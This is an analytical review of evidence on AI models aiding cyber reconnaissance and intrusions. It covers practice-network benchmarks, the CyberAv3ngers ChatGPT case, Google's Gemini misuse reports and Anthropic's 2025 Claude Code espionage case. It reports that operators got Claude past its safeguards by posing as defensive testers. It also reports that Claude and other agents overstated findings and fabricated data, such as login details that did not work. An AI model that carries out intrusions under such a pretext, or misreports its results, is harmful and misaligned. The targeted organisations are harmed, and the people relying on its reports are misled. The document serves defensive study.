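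Precision is easier to measure on a real network, because someone can check each report. The two versions of Lin and colleagues' agent each submitted 11 findings. Nine were valid for one version (82%) and six for the other (55%). For three other agents, the valid share was between 57% and 80%. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. One agent wrongly reported that it had logged in with a default password, because the server's reply contained a success code. The server had rejected the password and sent the agent back to the login page. Anthropic later described false findings in a real espionage campaign.

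These percentages apply to reported weaknesses, not to lists of machines. They would not carry over to another network even for the same agent, because precision depends on how common weaknesses are. Suppose an agent flags 90% of machines that have a serious weakness and wrongly flags 5% of machines that don't. On a practice network with 50 weak machines and 50 sound ones, it flags 45 weak machines and two or three sound ones, so its precision is about 95%. On a real network with 80 weak machines and 7,920 sound ones, the same agent flags 72 weak machines and 396 sound ones. Its recall is still 90%, but its precision is only about 15%.

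Practice networks usually have far more weaknesses than real ones, because they are built to give people something to find. In the test by Yu and colleagues, every target had a flaw, so an agent could name the wrong flaw but could not report one on a machine that had none.

Lin and colleagues also provide direct evidence that practice scores can be a poor guide to performance on a live network. They tested two agents, both using GPT-5, on a set of practice challenges called Cybench. The agents scored 48.6% and 45.9%, and the researchers attributed the difference to chance. On the university network, where points depended on how serious and how technically demanding the findings were, the first agent scored 53.2 and the second 19.4, the lowest of the 15 people and agents ranked. Each agent ran only once on the live network, so some of this difference could be luck.

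Several of these studies test the stages of an attack separately. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, points out that such tests start each stage from idealised conditions and cut off the information that would normally pass between stages. In a real intrusion, a wrong service name from an early scan can mislead an agent for hours, but a test that supplies the correct name at the start of the next stage doesn't measure the effect of that error.

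Few of the tests included anyone trying to stop the agent. AISI's networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI accepts that its results don't show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems. Some of the networks that Liu and colleagues built had defences, and agents repeatedly triggered decoy services and warnings in the logs. Lin and colleagues' test at the university was the most realistic of these, but the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious activity that they would otherwise have blocked.

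Practice scores can also understate what an attacker could do. An intruder can spend weeks on a network, while the researchers allowed agents only hours. The researchers scored agents by how many of the listed flaws they found, but an attacker may need only one. GPT-5.5's average of 16% amounts to about 18 working attacks per run across the 15 applications.

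## CyberAv3ngers: an Iran-linked group's questions to ChatGPT in 2024

In October 2024, OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to CyberAv3ngers, a hacking group that public reports link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of the country's armed forces. Unlike tests on practice networks, where researchers set the task, this case shows what real attackers wanted from a model, although outsiders have only OpenAI's description of the conversations.

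OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) describes a group that attacks industrial control systems, the equipment that runs waterworks, factories and power plants. The group usually targets programmable logic controllers, small computers that operate pumps and other machinery. In November 2023 it broke into controllers at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and in December an attack disrupted water services in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days. According to OpenAI, the group often relies on weak or factory-set passwords, well-documented flaws and open-source tools.

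### What OpenAI saw and what it inferred

Much of the group's activity on ChatGPT was reconnaissance. The operators asked which industrial equipment was common in Jordan and which electricity companies and contractors worked there. They asked for the default passwords of particular devices and for known flaws in various products. They also wanted help with scripts, some of which used public tools to search for vulnerable systems. Other questions were general ones about how to hide malicious code and what to do after a break-in. The operators still had to act on the answers themselves, unlike the spies who had Claude Code carry out much of an intrusion in 2025.

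OpenAI lists 17 examples of the group's requests and classes six as reconnaissance. It doesn't give the total number of requests, their dates or its reasons for choosing these examples, so the figures don't show how much of the group's activity was reconnaissance. The list also leaves out ChatGPT's responses, so readers cannot tell which requests it refused or, as with Temara's study, whether the reconnaissance was accurate.

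OpenAI's statements about targets are inferences. It writes that some requests "suggested an interest in, or targeting of," Jordan and Central Europe, but interest in a place does not necessarily mean targeting it. Two of the 17 examples mention Jordan. None mentions Central Europe, so OpenAI has not published its evidence for that part of the inference. None of the examples names an organisation that the group meant to attack.

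Someone who asks for a list of Jordan's electricity companies may be choosing a target or collecting background information. The group's history makes it more likely that it was choosing a target than it would be for most users, but that history comes from outside the conversation. SecurityWeek's headline described hackers using ChatGPT to plan attacks on industrial systems. OpenAI reported that the group used ChatGPT for help with research and coding, and did not connect any of the conversations to an actual attack.

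### The February 2024 disclosure

OpenAI took most of its labels for the requests from Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (February 2024). Microsoft proposed adding nine categories of malicious use to MITRE's catalogues of attackers' techniques. One was "LLM-informed reconnaissance", which it defined as using large language models (LLMs) to gather "actionable intelligence on technologies and potential vulnerabilities".

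Microsoft and OpenAI had together identified five state-linked groups that used OpenAI's models: two from China and one each from Russia, North Korea and Iran. Microsoft listed reconnaissance among the uses of every group except the Iranian one, which was not CyberAv3ngers. The Russian group asked about satellite communications and radar. The North Korean group looked for think tanks and experts concerned with North Korea. One Chinese group researched technologies and their weaknesses. The other asked about intelligence agencies, prominent people and other hackers, much as one might use a search engine.

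"LLM-informed reconnaissance" therefore covers much more than mapping networks. Microsoft does not describe any of the five groups asking for an organisation's IP ranges or domains, and the North Korean group's questions were about people. CyberAv3ngers came closer to network reconnaissance, because it asked about the equipment that companies in a particular country were likely to run. A count of cases in this category would still be a poor measure of how often attackers ask models to map networks.

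Microsoft and OpenAI found no significant attacks that used the models they monitored closely. In its own post, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of existing tools. Eight months later it used almost the same words about CyberAv3ngers. (Google has since published similar accounts of state-backed groups using its Gemini models.)

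### Was ChatGPT more useful than a search engine?

OpenAI says an attacker would once have used a search engine to find much of the information CyberAv3ngers wanted. It believes its models gave the group no "novel capability, resource, or information". It therefore saw little uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with a model beyond what they could do without it.

The group's attacks support this judgement because they relied on simple weaknesses and public tools. Much of the information it asked for is also in manufacturers' manuals and public lists of flaws. OpenAI does not date the conversations, so the group could already have been using ChatGPT in 2023, but nothing in OpenAI's description of the attacks suggests that they depended on ChatGPT.

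However, public information can still take a long time to find. Suppose an attacker wants 200 such facts, and each takes 15 minutes to find with a search engine but one minute with ChatGPT. Finding them all would take 50 hours with the search engine and just over three with ChatGPT. The attacker would gain no new ability, but a small team could research several countries in the time it used to spend on one. If the answers are unreliable and the attacker spends ten minutes checking each one, the total rises to almost 37 hours and much of the time saved is lost.

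A more recent example suggests that the saving can be far larger. The security company Claroty told Axios that it used AI to recreate six months of manual research on one manufacturer's refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6 (Sabin, 2026, *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*). Claroty's staff are specialists who already had the results of the manual work, so they knew what to look for and could recognise a good answer. Sabin does not report how many mistakes the AI made. The models of 2026 are also much stronger than those CyberAv3ngers used in 2024.

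A model can also help an operator who reads Persian understand a manual that exists only in English or German. OpenAI does not mention which languages CyberAv3ngers used, but its full October report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), describes another Iranian group that had ChatGPT translate the LinkedIn profiles of Pakistani security professionals into Persian. Ordinary translation software could have done that, so ChatGPT probably helped only a little.

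A language model differs most from a search engine when the attacker doesn't know what to search for. Anyone who knows a device's name can look up its manual, but someone who asks what equipment is common in a country may learn of a product they had never heard of. CyberAv3ngers named the devices when it asked for their factory-set passwords, so it already knew of them. It could have learned the names from an earlier answer, but OpenAI does not publish the order of the questions.

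OpenAI can check that order in its records, but it cannot tell from them whether the operators had already read about a device elsewhere, whether they tried the password, or how long they would have searched without ChatGPT. Conversations show what a model supplied, but to measure uplift, researchers would have to compare people who have the model with similar people who have only a search engine.

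As evidence besides the conversations, OpenAI cites tests of GPT-4 that it ran with outside security experts, and its own assessment that GPT-4o did not materially improve attackers' ability to exploit flaws in real systems. But exploiting a flaw is a different task from finding out who uses the affected product. OpenAI also has an interest in concluding that its products gave attackers little help.

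The amount of help also depends on who is asking. The day after the February disclosure, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *Hacking with AI* (2024), which assesses whether generative AI can help hackers according to the phase of attack and type of attacker. A novice may not know that industrial controllers come with factory-set passwords, so a basic explanation could make possible an attack they would not otherwise have attempted. An expert already knows this and saves only a few minutes.

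CyberAv3ngers doesn't clearly belong to either group. It had already broken into working industrial controllers, yet somebody using its accounts asked why a short piece of code returned an error. That person could have been a junior member, or a skilled one who preferred asking to reading documentation. OpenAI's judgement makes most sense if the operators were experienced, and would be much less safe if beginners had asked the same questions.

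Some security specialists now expect AI to help beginners the most in industrial attacks. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that a shortage of know-how has kept these attacks rare, and that a model supplies the missing knowledge when it recognises an industrial gateway on a network map and explains why it matters. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, thinks AI tools will soon make up for the difference in skill between ordinary criminals and the specialists who used to carry out such attacks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that one AI agent already lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations. These sources don't show that ChatGPT gave anyone this much help in 2024.

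### What the questions gave away

OpenAI also learned about the group's possible targets from its questions. Earlier public reports had focused on the group's attacks on industrial controllers, but its questions named other technologies and software that it might try to exploit. The questions also suggested an interest in Jordan and Central Europe, while the infrastructure it had attacked before was typically associated with Israel, the United States or Ireland.

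An AI company can sometimes learn such things before an attack. OpenAI found that malicious users mostly turned to its models after they had set up email and social media accounts but before they released any malware or posts. The Iranian group that translated the LinkedIn profiles also asked for help with unfinished malware for Android phones. From the group's requests, OpenAI learned how it had set up the server that would control infected phones. OpenAI also learned that the group seemed to be testing a separate tool, for collecting Instagram profiles, on a journalist critical of the Iranian government.

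People tend to give a chatbot more context than they give a search engine, and programmers paste in their code. An attacker who uses a chatbot to save time may therefore reveal more to the company that runs it than a search company could learn from a few search terms.

OpenAI could interpret the questions only because someone had told it who was asking. A tip led it to CyberAv3ngers, and it relied on "a credible source" to identify the group. Tips also led it to the other two hacking cases in the October report. In February, Microsoft had started from computers and accounts it already associated with known groups, and passed its findings to OpenAI.

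Without that outside information, a question about a factory-set password could just as well come from a maintenance engineer who has lost the manual. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places such ambiguous requests in a "gray zone". Users' explanations help only a little, because attackers sometimes claim a trusted role to get past a model's safeguards, according to Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026). The published cases therefore mostly concern groups that somebody was already watching, and do not show how many others asked similar questions unnoticed.

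By banning the accounts, OpenAI also lost the ability to see what the group did with them. OpenAI does not report whether it warned any companies in Jordan or Central Europe before the ban.

### The group's use of AI since 2024

By late 2026, CyberAv3ngers seemed to have moved beyond individual chatbot accounts. Sabin reports that Recorded Future, a company that tracks hacking groups, found signs that the group had set up software for reaching several AI models through one interface. Servers probably associated with the group had also communicated with servers that host Anthropic's Claude, though this traffic does not show what anyone asked. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) adds that Recorded Future found chat applications for Persian speakers on infrastructure the group probably used, but had not confirmed any specific misuse of Claude.

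The group's interests could be harder to follow if it divides its questions among several models, because each company would see only some of them. No AI company would see the questions if the group ran an open-weight model on its own computers. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* points to growing evidence that Iran and its proxies use open-weight models.

Between August and October 2026, Recorded Future saw infrastructure linked to the group probing or trying to exploit firewalls in six Middle Eastern countries, including Jordan. This only weakly supports OpenAI's inference about the group's interests, because the activity came two years later and also covered five other countries.

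The group's attacks have become more dangerous, but it is unclear how much AI contributed. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes how the group moved from defacing control screens to manipulating safety controls at American and British water and energy organisations. The group still depends on finding controllers that owners have left open to the internet.

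In October 2026, an attacker changed the settings of refrigeration equipment at more than 700 shops in France. The French government blamed an IRGC unit, and Recorded Future thinks CyberAv3ngers is probably part of that unit. But Recorded Future has not linked the group's own infrastructure to the attack or established whether the attacker used AI.

American agencies had warned in August of attackers using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers. Those attackers remain unidentified (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*), so the campaign is not evidence about CyberAv3ngers. The attackers found exposed controllers through internet scanning platforms, which do not require a language model. Iran is at war with the United States, and Sabin attributes the recent rise in industrial hacking more to geopolitics than to AI.

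## State-backed groups using Gemini, 2024 to 2026

CyberAv3ngers was a single group, and OpenAI published only 17 of its requests. In a series of reports that began in January 2025, Google has described how dozens of groups used Gemini, its chatbot and family of language models. The reports come from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, a team that tracks hackers and protects Google's users from them.

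For the first report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google searched Gemini's users for government-backed groups it was already tracking by technical signals. Analysts then examined the groups' prompts, partly with a language model. They found groups from more than 20 countries, including over 20 groups backed by China, over ten by Iran, nine by North Korea and three by Russia. Iranian groups used Gemini the most. The Russian groups used it little, and Google suggests they may have been avoiding Western products or running models on their own computers.

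### Network ranges and domain names

Some Chinese groups asked Gemini for the same kinds of information that Temara had requested from ChatGPT in 2023. They requested the US government's network ranges and the domain names of targets, most of which were government agencies, in eight countries. Google does not publish Gemini's replies or say whether they were right. As with companies, the domain names were probably easier for a model to supply than the network ranges.

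Another Chinese group, APT41, asked Gemini for its own IP address and network configuration. Gemini gave only general details that were already public. (Google uses "APT", short for "advanced persistent threat", for government-backed hacking.) Attackers also asked about networks they seemed to have entered already. One group wanted to identify the IP addresses of a network's administrators, a form of internal reconnaissance.

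A chart in Google's January report gives eight examples of reconnaissance by Chinese, Iranian and North Korean groups. Only one concerns network ranges and domain names, two concern people (defence experts and American intelligence staff), and most of the others concern whole organisations, such as armed forces and companies. Google does not count the questions of each kind.

North Korean groups, for example, asked about companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries. They also asked where South Korea's nuclear power plants were and how secure they were. According to Google, Gemini replied with public facts that were easy to find with an online search. OpenAI had said much the same about the information CyberAv3ngers wanted.

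Google concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". It let attackers work faster and do more, but Google saw no sign that they were developing new capabilities.

### More questions about people

The next report, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), covers reconnaissance in less detail. A suspected Chinese group used Gemini for "initial reconnaissance on targets of interest", but Google does not describe what the group asked. The group also used Gemini for help with cloud systems it did not know well, including how to identify certain systems. For that work, Gemini supplied general knowledge, and the group had to get facts about the victim from the victim's own network.

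The Iranian group APT42 used Gemini to help develop and test a tool for searching personal data. The tool was meant to turn ordinary questions into database queries, so that an operator could find out who owned a phone number, where someone had travelled or which people had something in common. The data did not come from Gemini, and Google does not say whose data it was or whether the tool ever worked.

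The November report also describes malware that APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used against Ukraine. The malware queried a language model to generate commands that would collect information about the infected computer and its network. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. But ordinary malware can collect the same information with prewritten commands, so the attackers probably learned nothing extra about the network by using the model.

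When Google said in the same report that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains", it was referring to malware of this kind. About the Chinese group and APT42, it repeated its January finding that attackers used Gemini for productivity and not for novel capabilities.

By February 2026, most of the reconnaissance Google described was about people. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025 and gives five main examples, four of which mostly concern individuals or information that would help an attacker deceive them.

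APT42 searched for particular organisations' official email addresses. It also researched possible business partners to find a believable reason for contacting a target, and gave Gemini a target's biography to work out what sort of person the target would reply to. UNC2970, a North Korean group whose members pose as recruiters, asked about large defence and cybersecurity companies, their technical jobs and what those jobs paid. (Google uses "UNC" for groups it has not fully classified.) Real job seekers ask the same questions, and Google says this blurs the line between professional research and reconnaissance. The other two groups, UNC6418 and Temp.HEX, also looked for information about people.

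The fifth group, APT31, was more interested in technology. The Chinese group's operator claimed to be a security researcher and had Gemini analyse possible weaknesses in the systems of specific American targets and plan how to test them. Google doesn't report whether the weaknesses existed or whether the group carried out the plans.

People may feature so heavily for several reasons. Many intrusions begin with phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malware, and a phisher needs to know more about the recipient than about the network. Language models are also good at summarising what is publicly known about somebody and at writing to them in their own language. Attackers already had scan databases for facts about machines, and these were probably more reliable than a chatbot's memory.

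Google may also find it easier to notice research on people than research on networks. It runs one of the world's largest email services, so it can sometimes see a phishing message arrive after someone has asked Gemini about the recipient. It sees much less when someone scans another company's network.

### When an attack follows a question

Google says in its February report that it had begun to see direct and indirect links between the use of Gemini and real attacks. The clearest link involves UNC6418, which used Gemini to look for email addresses and sensitive account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of these accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Google has not attributed UNC6418 to any country, so the group may not be state-backed.

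This sequence is good evidence that the questions were preparation for an attack. A journalist or student might have asked about the same accounts, but would not then have sent phishing messages to them. OpenAI had no such evidence about CyberAv3ngers and could only infer the group's interest in Jordan from its questions.

The strength of the evidence depends partly on how many accounts the campaign targeted, which Google does not say. Suppose a group asks about five of 100 accounts that an attacker of Ukraine's defence sector might choose. If its campaign then targets five of the 100 at random, the chance that they are the same five is about one in 75 million. If it targets 50 at random, the chance that all five are among them is about 3%, so a match would be weaker evidence.

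Even a perfect match would not prove that Gemini helped. UNC6418 could have chosen its targets first, got nothing useful from Gemini, and then found the addresses elsewhere, and Google would have observed the same sequence. Google does not report what Gemini replied, whether the phishing messages used the reply, or whether anyone fell for them.

A phishing message sent to an email address that Gemini had made up could provide better evidence, because the group would almost certainly have got the address from Gemini. Google has Gemini's records and may have some of the phishing messages, so it might be able to compare them, but it has not published such a comparison.

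The link between research and targeting is weaker for Temp.HEX, a group based in China. It used Gemini and other AI tools to compile details about particular people, including targets in Pakistan, and about the structure and operations of separatist organisations in various countries. Google saw no direct targeting as a result of this research, but the group soon afterwards included "similar targets in Pakistan" in a campaign.

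Because the targets were only "similar", the overlap could be a coincidence. If Temp.HEX includes Pakistani targets in a third of its campaigns anyway, its next campaign would have a one-in-three chance of including them even if nobody had used the research. Google doesn't say how often the group attacks Pakistan. An order to collect intelligence on Pakistan could also have led to both the research and the campaign, in which case the campaign might have gone ahead in the same way without Gemini.

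In January 2025, Google reported that one North Korean group had asked Gemini about some of the organisations it had tried to attack, apparently after those attempts. The overlap shows that the group had a lasting interest in these organisations, and it may have been preparing another attempt. The questions cannot have helped with attacks that had already happened.

### How accurate was Gemini?

Google does not report how often Gemini's answers about targets were right. In February it wrote that the "speed and accuracy" of language models can spare attackers the manual work of profiling victims, but it gave no measurement of either.

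The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports the closest thing to a documented error, in attack code that criminals probably wrote with a model's help. Google does not think the model was Gemini. The code included a made-up severity score for the flaw it exploited, but this did not hinder the attackers because the code did not depend on the score.

Mistakes about email addresses would also do attackers little harm. A message to a nonexistent address usually bounces, and many organisations use one format for all their addresses, so a model can often guess an address from a name. Wrong network ranges are more of a problem, but in most of the cases Google describes in the greatest detail, a model could be wrong fairly often and still be useful.

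### From "productivity gains" to "industrial-scale" use

Google's overall judgement seemed to change between February and May 2026. In February, it reported productivity gains but had not yet seen government-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". In May, it described a transition by attackers to the "industrial-scale application of generative models".

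These statements are compatible because the February one describes what attackers can do, while the May one describes the scale of their activity. Google's tone also changed less than the two phrases suggest, since in February it had already called language models "essential tools" for government-backed groups.

Most of Google's evidence of large-scale use concerns activities other than reconnaissance. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts about known software flaws and ways to exploit them. Other attackers automated account creation to get around a model's usage limits. Google gives examples of reconnaissance but no volumes, so it isn't possible to tell how much it had grown.

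The examples are again mainly about people. Attackers asked models to list who reported to whom in particular departments of large companies, especially finance, internal security and human resources. They also asked which outside firms the companies dealt with. Google says such information helps attackers write convincing messages to staff who have access to sensitive data or the power to change systems. One attacker tried to find out the exact make and model of an important target's computer, and asked for photographs of the person using it. Google does not say whether the model found any.

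The change in judgement may also partly reflect a change in Google's evidence. The January 2025 report was about the Gemini web application. By May 2026, Google was also drawing on its wider research and on the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins. Some of the most striking cases in the later reports did not come from Gemini's records. For example, APT28's malware used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

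Google still sees more of how groups use Gemini than of how they use other companies' models, so a group that switched to another model could appear to have lost interest in AI. Google usually disables the accounts of groups it finds misusing Gemini, which gives them a reason to switch.

### Agents against a Japanese technology firm

The May report also describes a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents for network reconnaissance, rather than only asking a chatbot questions. Its targets were a Japanese technology firm and what Google calls a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents mapped the attack surface, and the system kept a lasting record of its findings and selected each next tool automatically. The group also used agents to look for weaknesses and check whether they were real.

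These agents could collect current facts, unlike a chatbot answering from memory, but they may have made the same mistakes as agents on practice networks, which misread results and lost track of earlier ones. A lasting record should help agents keep track of results, but it would also preserve errors, such as another company's server recorded as the target's.

Google does not report how many machines the agents found, how many of those belonged to the two targets, how well the agents checked the weaknesses, how often a person stepped in, or whether the group broke into either organisation. It says the case "suggests a transition" towards systems that can expand this sort of discovery with little human oversight. The case shows that a suspected state-linked group was trying such systems on real organisations by spring 2026, but not that the systems worked better than an experienced person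 with ordinary scanning tools.

### The reports of September and November 2026

Google published two more reports in 2026. The September edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", describes some state-linked groups that were still using AI much as they had in 2025. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a China-linked group called Basin Castle used language models to profile important targets, and an Iran-linked group called Calanque Ion used Gemini and other AI tools in its search for email addresses.

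Calanque Ion closely resembles APT42, which had also used Gemini to look for email addresses and translate messages, and they could be the same group. In July 2026, Google began giving hacking groups new, randomly generated names (Amir, 2026, *Google has a new way of talking about the latest cyber threats*). Cybersecurity Dive gives no older name for either group, so anyone counting the names in Google's reports might count some groups twice.

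Another China-linked espionage group tried to design an agent that would observe a target, scan its ports and analyse its services, but CyberInsider reports that the group never got beyond trying to build it. So not every state-linked group could or would repeat the Japanese case of four months earlier. At least one financially motivated attacker had gone further. In the second quarter of 2026, the attacker used agents to build and launch, in under six hours, a large operation to steal login details.

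Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This is an assumption rather than a count, though it may well be true. Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

Ten weeks later, Google wrote in the subtitle of the November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that agentic activity "Crosses a Significant Threshold". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google believes the hackers' intrusion was the first in which AI did everything without human involvement. The attackers seem to have targeted French websites in media, entertainment and education.

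Google did not attribute the attack to any group or government, and its only evidence that the attackers spoke Russian is comments in their code, so the case is weak evidence of what state-backed groups can do. The November report also has some evidence about such groups. Otto mentions a China-linked group that was building an automated attack system, probably for espionage. Google also saw attackers use freely available agent systems against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia, though Otto does not identify the attackers.

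Google has a commercial interest in this subject. Its post announcing the November findings, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), also promotes a Gemini-based security product as a defence against such attacks. That interest does not make the findings wrong, but the headline is broader than its evidence, which is one fully automated operation.

The November attack also needed a different kind of reconnaissance from most of the earlier cases. The attackers' system analysed updates to widely used software, identified the flaws they fixed and wrote code to exploit them. An attacker who starts with a flaw can attack any site that has not installed the update, without knowing much about the organisation that runs it. Stealing files from a particular defence company still requires finding out which machines it runs and who works there.

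## Claude Code in the espionage campaign of 2025, and its successors

Six months before Google described AI agents mapping a Japanese technology firm, Anthropic reported a larger case involving its own model, Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for attackers who misuse AI.) The group used Claude Code, which lets Claude write and run programs, so the model could carry out an intrusion as well as answer questions about one.

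The group's operators chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They told Claude they were testing the targets' defences. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts over the following ten days. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

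### What Claude found out about the targets

After an operator entered a target, Claude listed the target's systems, examined how users logged in and looked for possible weaknesses. It often did this for several targets at once. According to Anthropic, Claude needed little guidance and catalogued hundreds of services and endpoints (the addresses at which programs accept requests).

Claude also carried out internal reconnaissance. In one network that the group had broken into, it found internal services, mapped several IP ranges and identified the most valuable systems, including databases.

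Anthropic calls the map of this network "complete", but Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so its records would not show any machine that Claude missed. Only the network's owner could measure what share of the machines Claude found, and Anthropic does not name the owner.

It is also unclear whether Claude had to work out which addresses belonged to a target. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote in testimony for a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2025 that an operator might enter, for example, "an entity, or an entity's network". If the operators supplied the network, Claude did not have to identify a named organisation's IP ranges, as Temara had asked ChatGPT to do in 2023.

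People decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that Claude returned a list of everything it had found on a target and did not start the penetration test until a person had reviewed the list.

That review gave the operators a chance to remove machines that belonged to somebody else. Anthropic has not published the share they removed, which would be the closest measure of the precision of Claude's reconnaissance.

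In one example in Anthropic's report, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and confirmed that the code worked, all before a person approved the attack. The example may leave out an earlier human review. Even so, Claude had done much more than list services before it needed permission to attack.

### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimated from the volume and pace of requests and from patterns of activity that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The estimate apparently excludes building the system that gave Claude its tasks. Klein told CyberScoop that people built this system and that it was the hardest part of the operation.

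Leaving out the work of building the system could make Claude's share look much larger. Suppose the tactical work would have taken people 1,000 hours, and Claude did the equivalent of 850 of them, or 85%. If the operators had spent another 500 hours building the system, Claude's share would fall to 850 out of 1,500, or 57%. It would rise to 68% after a second campaign of the same size, because the group could reuse the system.

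In Anthropic's example timings for an attack, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Even at ten minutes of review for every hour of Claude's work, one person could oversee about six such attacks at a time, which fits Anthropic's account of a few people attacking many targets. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator.

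The timings are much less informative about reconnaissance because they cover five tasks together: scanning the target, analysing a flaw, writing code to exploit it, breaking in, and exploring the network from within. Anthropic does not give a separate time for each, so Claude could have spent most of the hours on reconnaissance or only a few minutes.

The example also shows how long Claude ran, but not how much human labour it saved, since a conventional scanner can also run unattended for an hour. Anthropic writes in a web summary of the report that Claude did the reconnaissance in "a fraction of the time" a team of human hackers would have needed, but it gives no times for either.

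Ten minutes also seems too short for a person to check an inventory of systems properly. If the list had 300 services, an operator would have two seconds for each. The operators may have checked only the few findings the attack depended on, or checked the others at a time the example leaves out.

Anthropic's web summary originally said that Claude made thousands of requests per second at its peak. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. That rate is too fast for a person working by hand but easy for ordinary scanning software.

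### Findings that Claude overstated or invented

According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" in its reports to its operators. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

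Anthropic gives no error rate, and its accounts differ on how often Claude invented things. The November report and the web summary both use the word "occasionally". A month later, Graham testified that the models "frequently hallucinated", though he may have been counting overstatements as well as inventions. Neither word gives a rate, since "occasionally" could mean four or 20 inventions in 200 findings.

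None of the errors that Anthropic describes involves an invented machine, service or IP range. Claude may have made few such errors because it was reading tool output and did not have to rely on memory. But these errors would be harder for Anthropic to notice. When Claude tries a false password, the session record shows the failed login, whereas a server that Claude wrongly lists as the target's may stay on the list without anyone testing it.

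The amount of checking needed depends more on the number of findings than on the number of errors. An operator who cannot tell which ten of 100 findings are false must check all 100. Claude could do some of this itself by trying the passwords it had collected. It was harder for Claude to tell whether a document was secret, because that requires knowing what is already public.

Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that Claude's false reports of success may explain why the group broke into so few of its targets. Good defences would explain the low success rate equally well. Anthropic does not report why the other attempts failed, and nobody knows how many of the same 30 organisations a human team would have broken into.

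### The dispute over evidence

Many security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an intruder, such as the addresses of the computers used in an attack, which other organisations can look for in their own records. Murray explains that without these traces, defenders could not find out whether the same group had attacked them.

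Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "there's nothing in the report" for defenders to act on, and that existing products could already detect the techniques it described. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes another post in which he judged that the operational impact should probably be zero. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who goes by "Kostas T" and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

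Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted more detail. She pointed out that outsiders did not know where the model had hallucinated, how often people had to step in, or which tasks standard tools could have done just as well.

Klein replied, also in CyberScoop, that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to publish them. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI companies. This helped those partners, but a chemical manufacturer without such an agreement still could not search its own records for them, and independent researchers could not confirm the campaign.

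Publishing the indicators would have settled only part of the dispute. A company that found the attackers' addresses in its logs could confirm the attack, but could not tell how much of the work a model had done. The evidence for that is in Anthropic's records of Claude's sessions, so only Anthropic, or an outsider it allows to read them, can answer Easterly's questions.

Other critics doubted that Claude could have done so much. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The university test by Lin and colleagues, published a month after Anthropic's report, is evidence against this view because its agents also found real weaknesses on a live network.

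Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. This is partly true of reconnaissance, but Claude also picked out the most valuable systems in a network. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, considered the attacks themselves trivial but found it significant that a model largely coordinated them.

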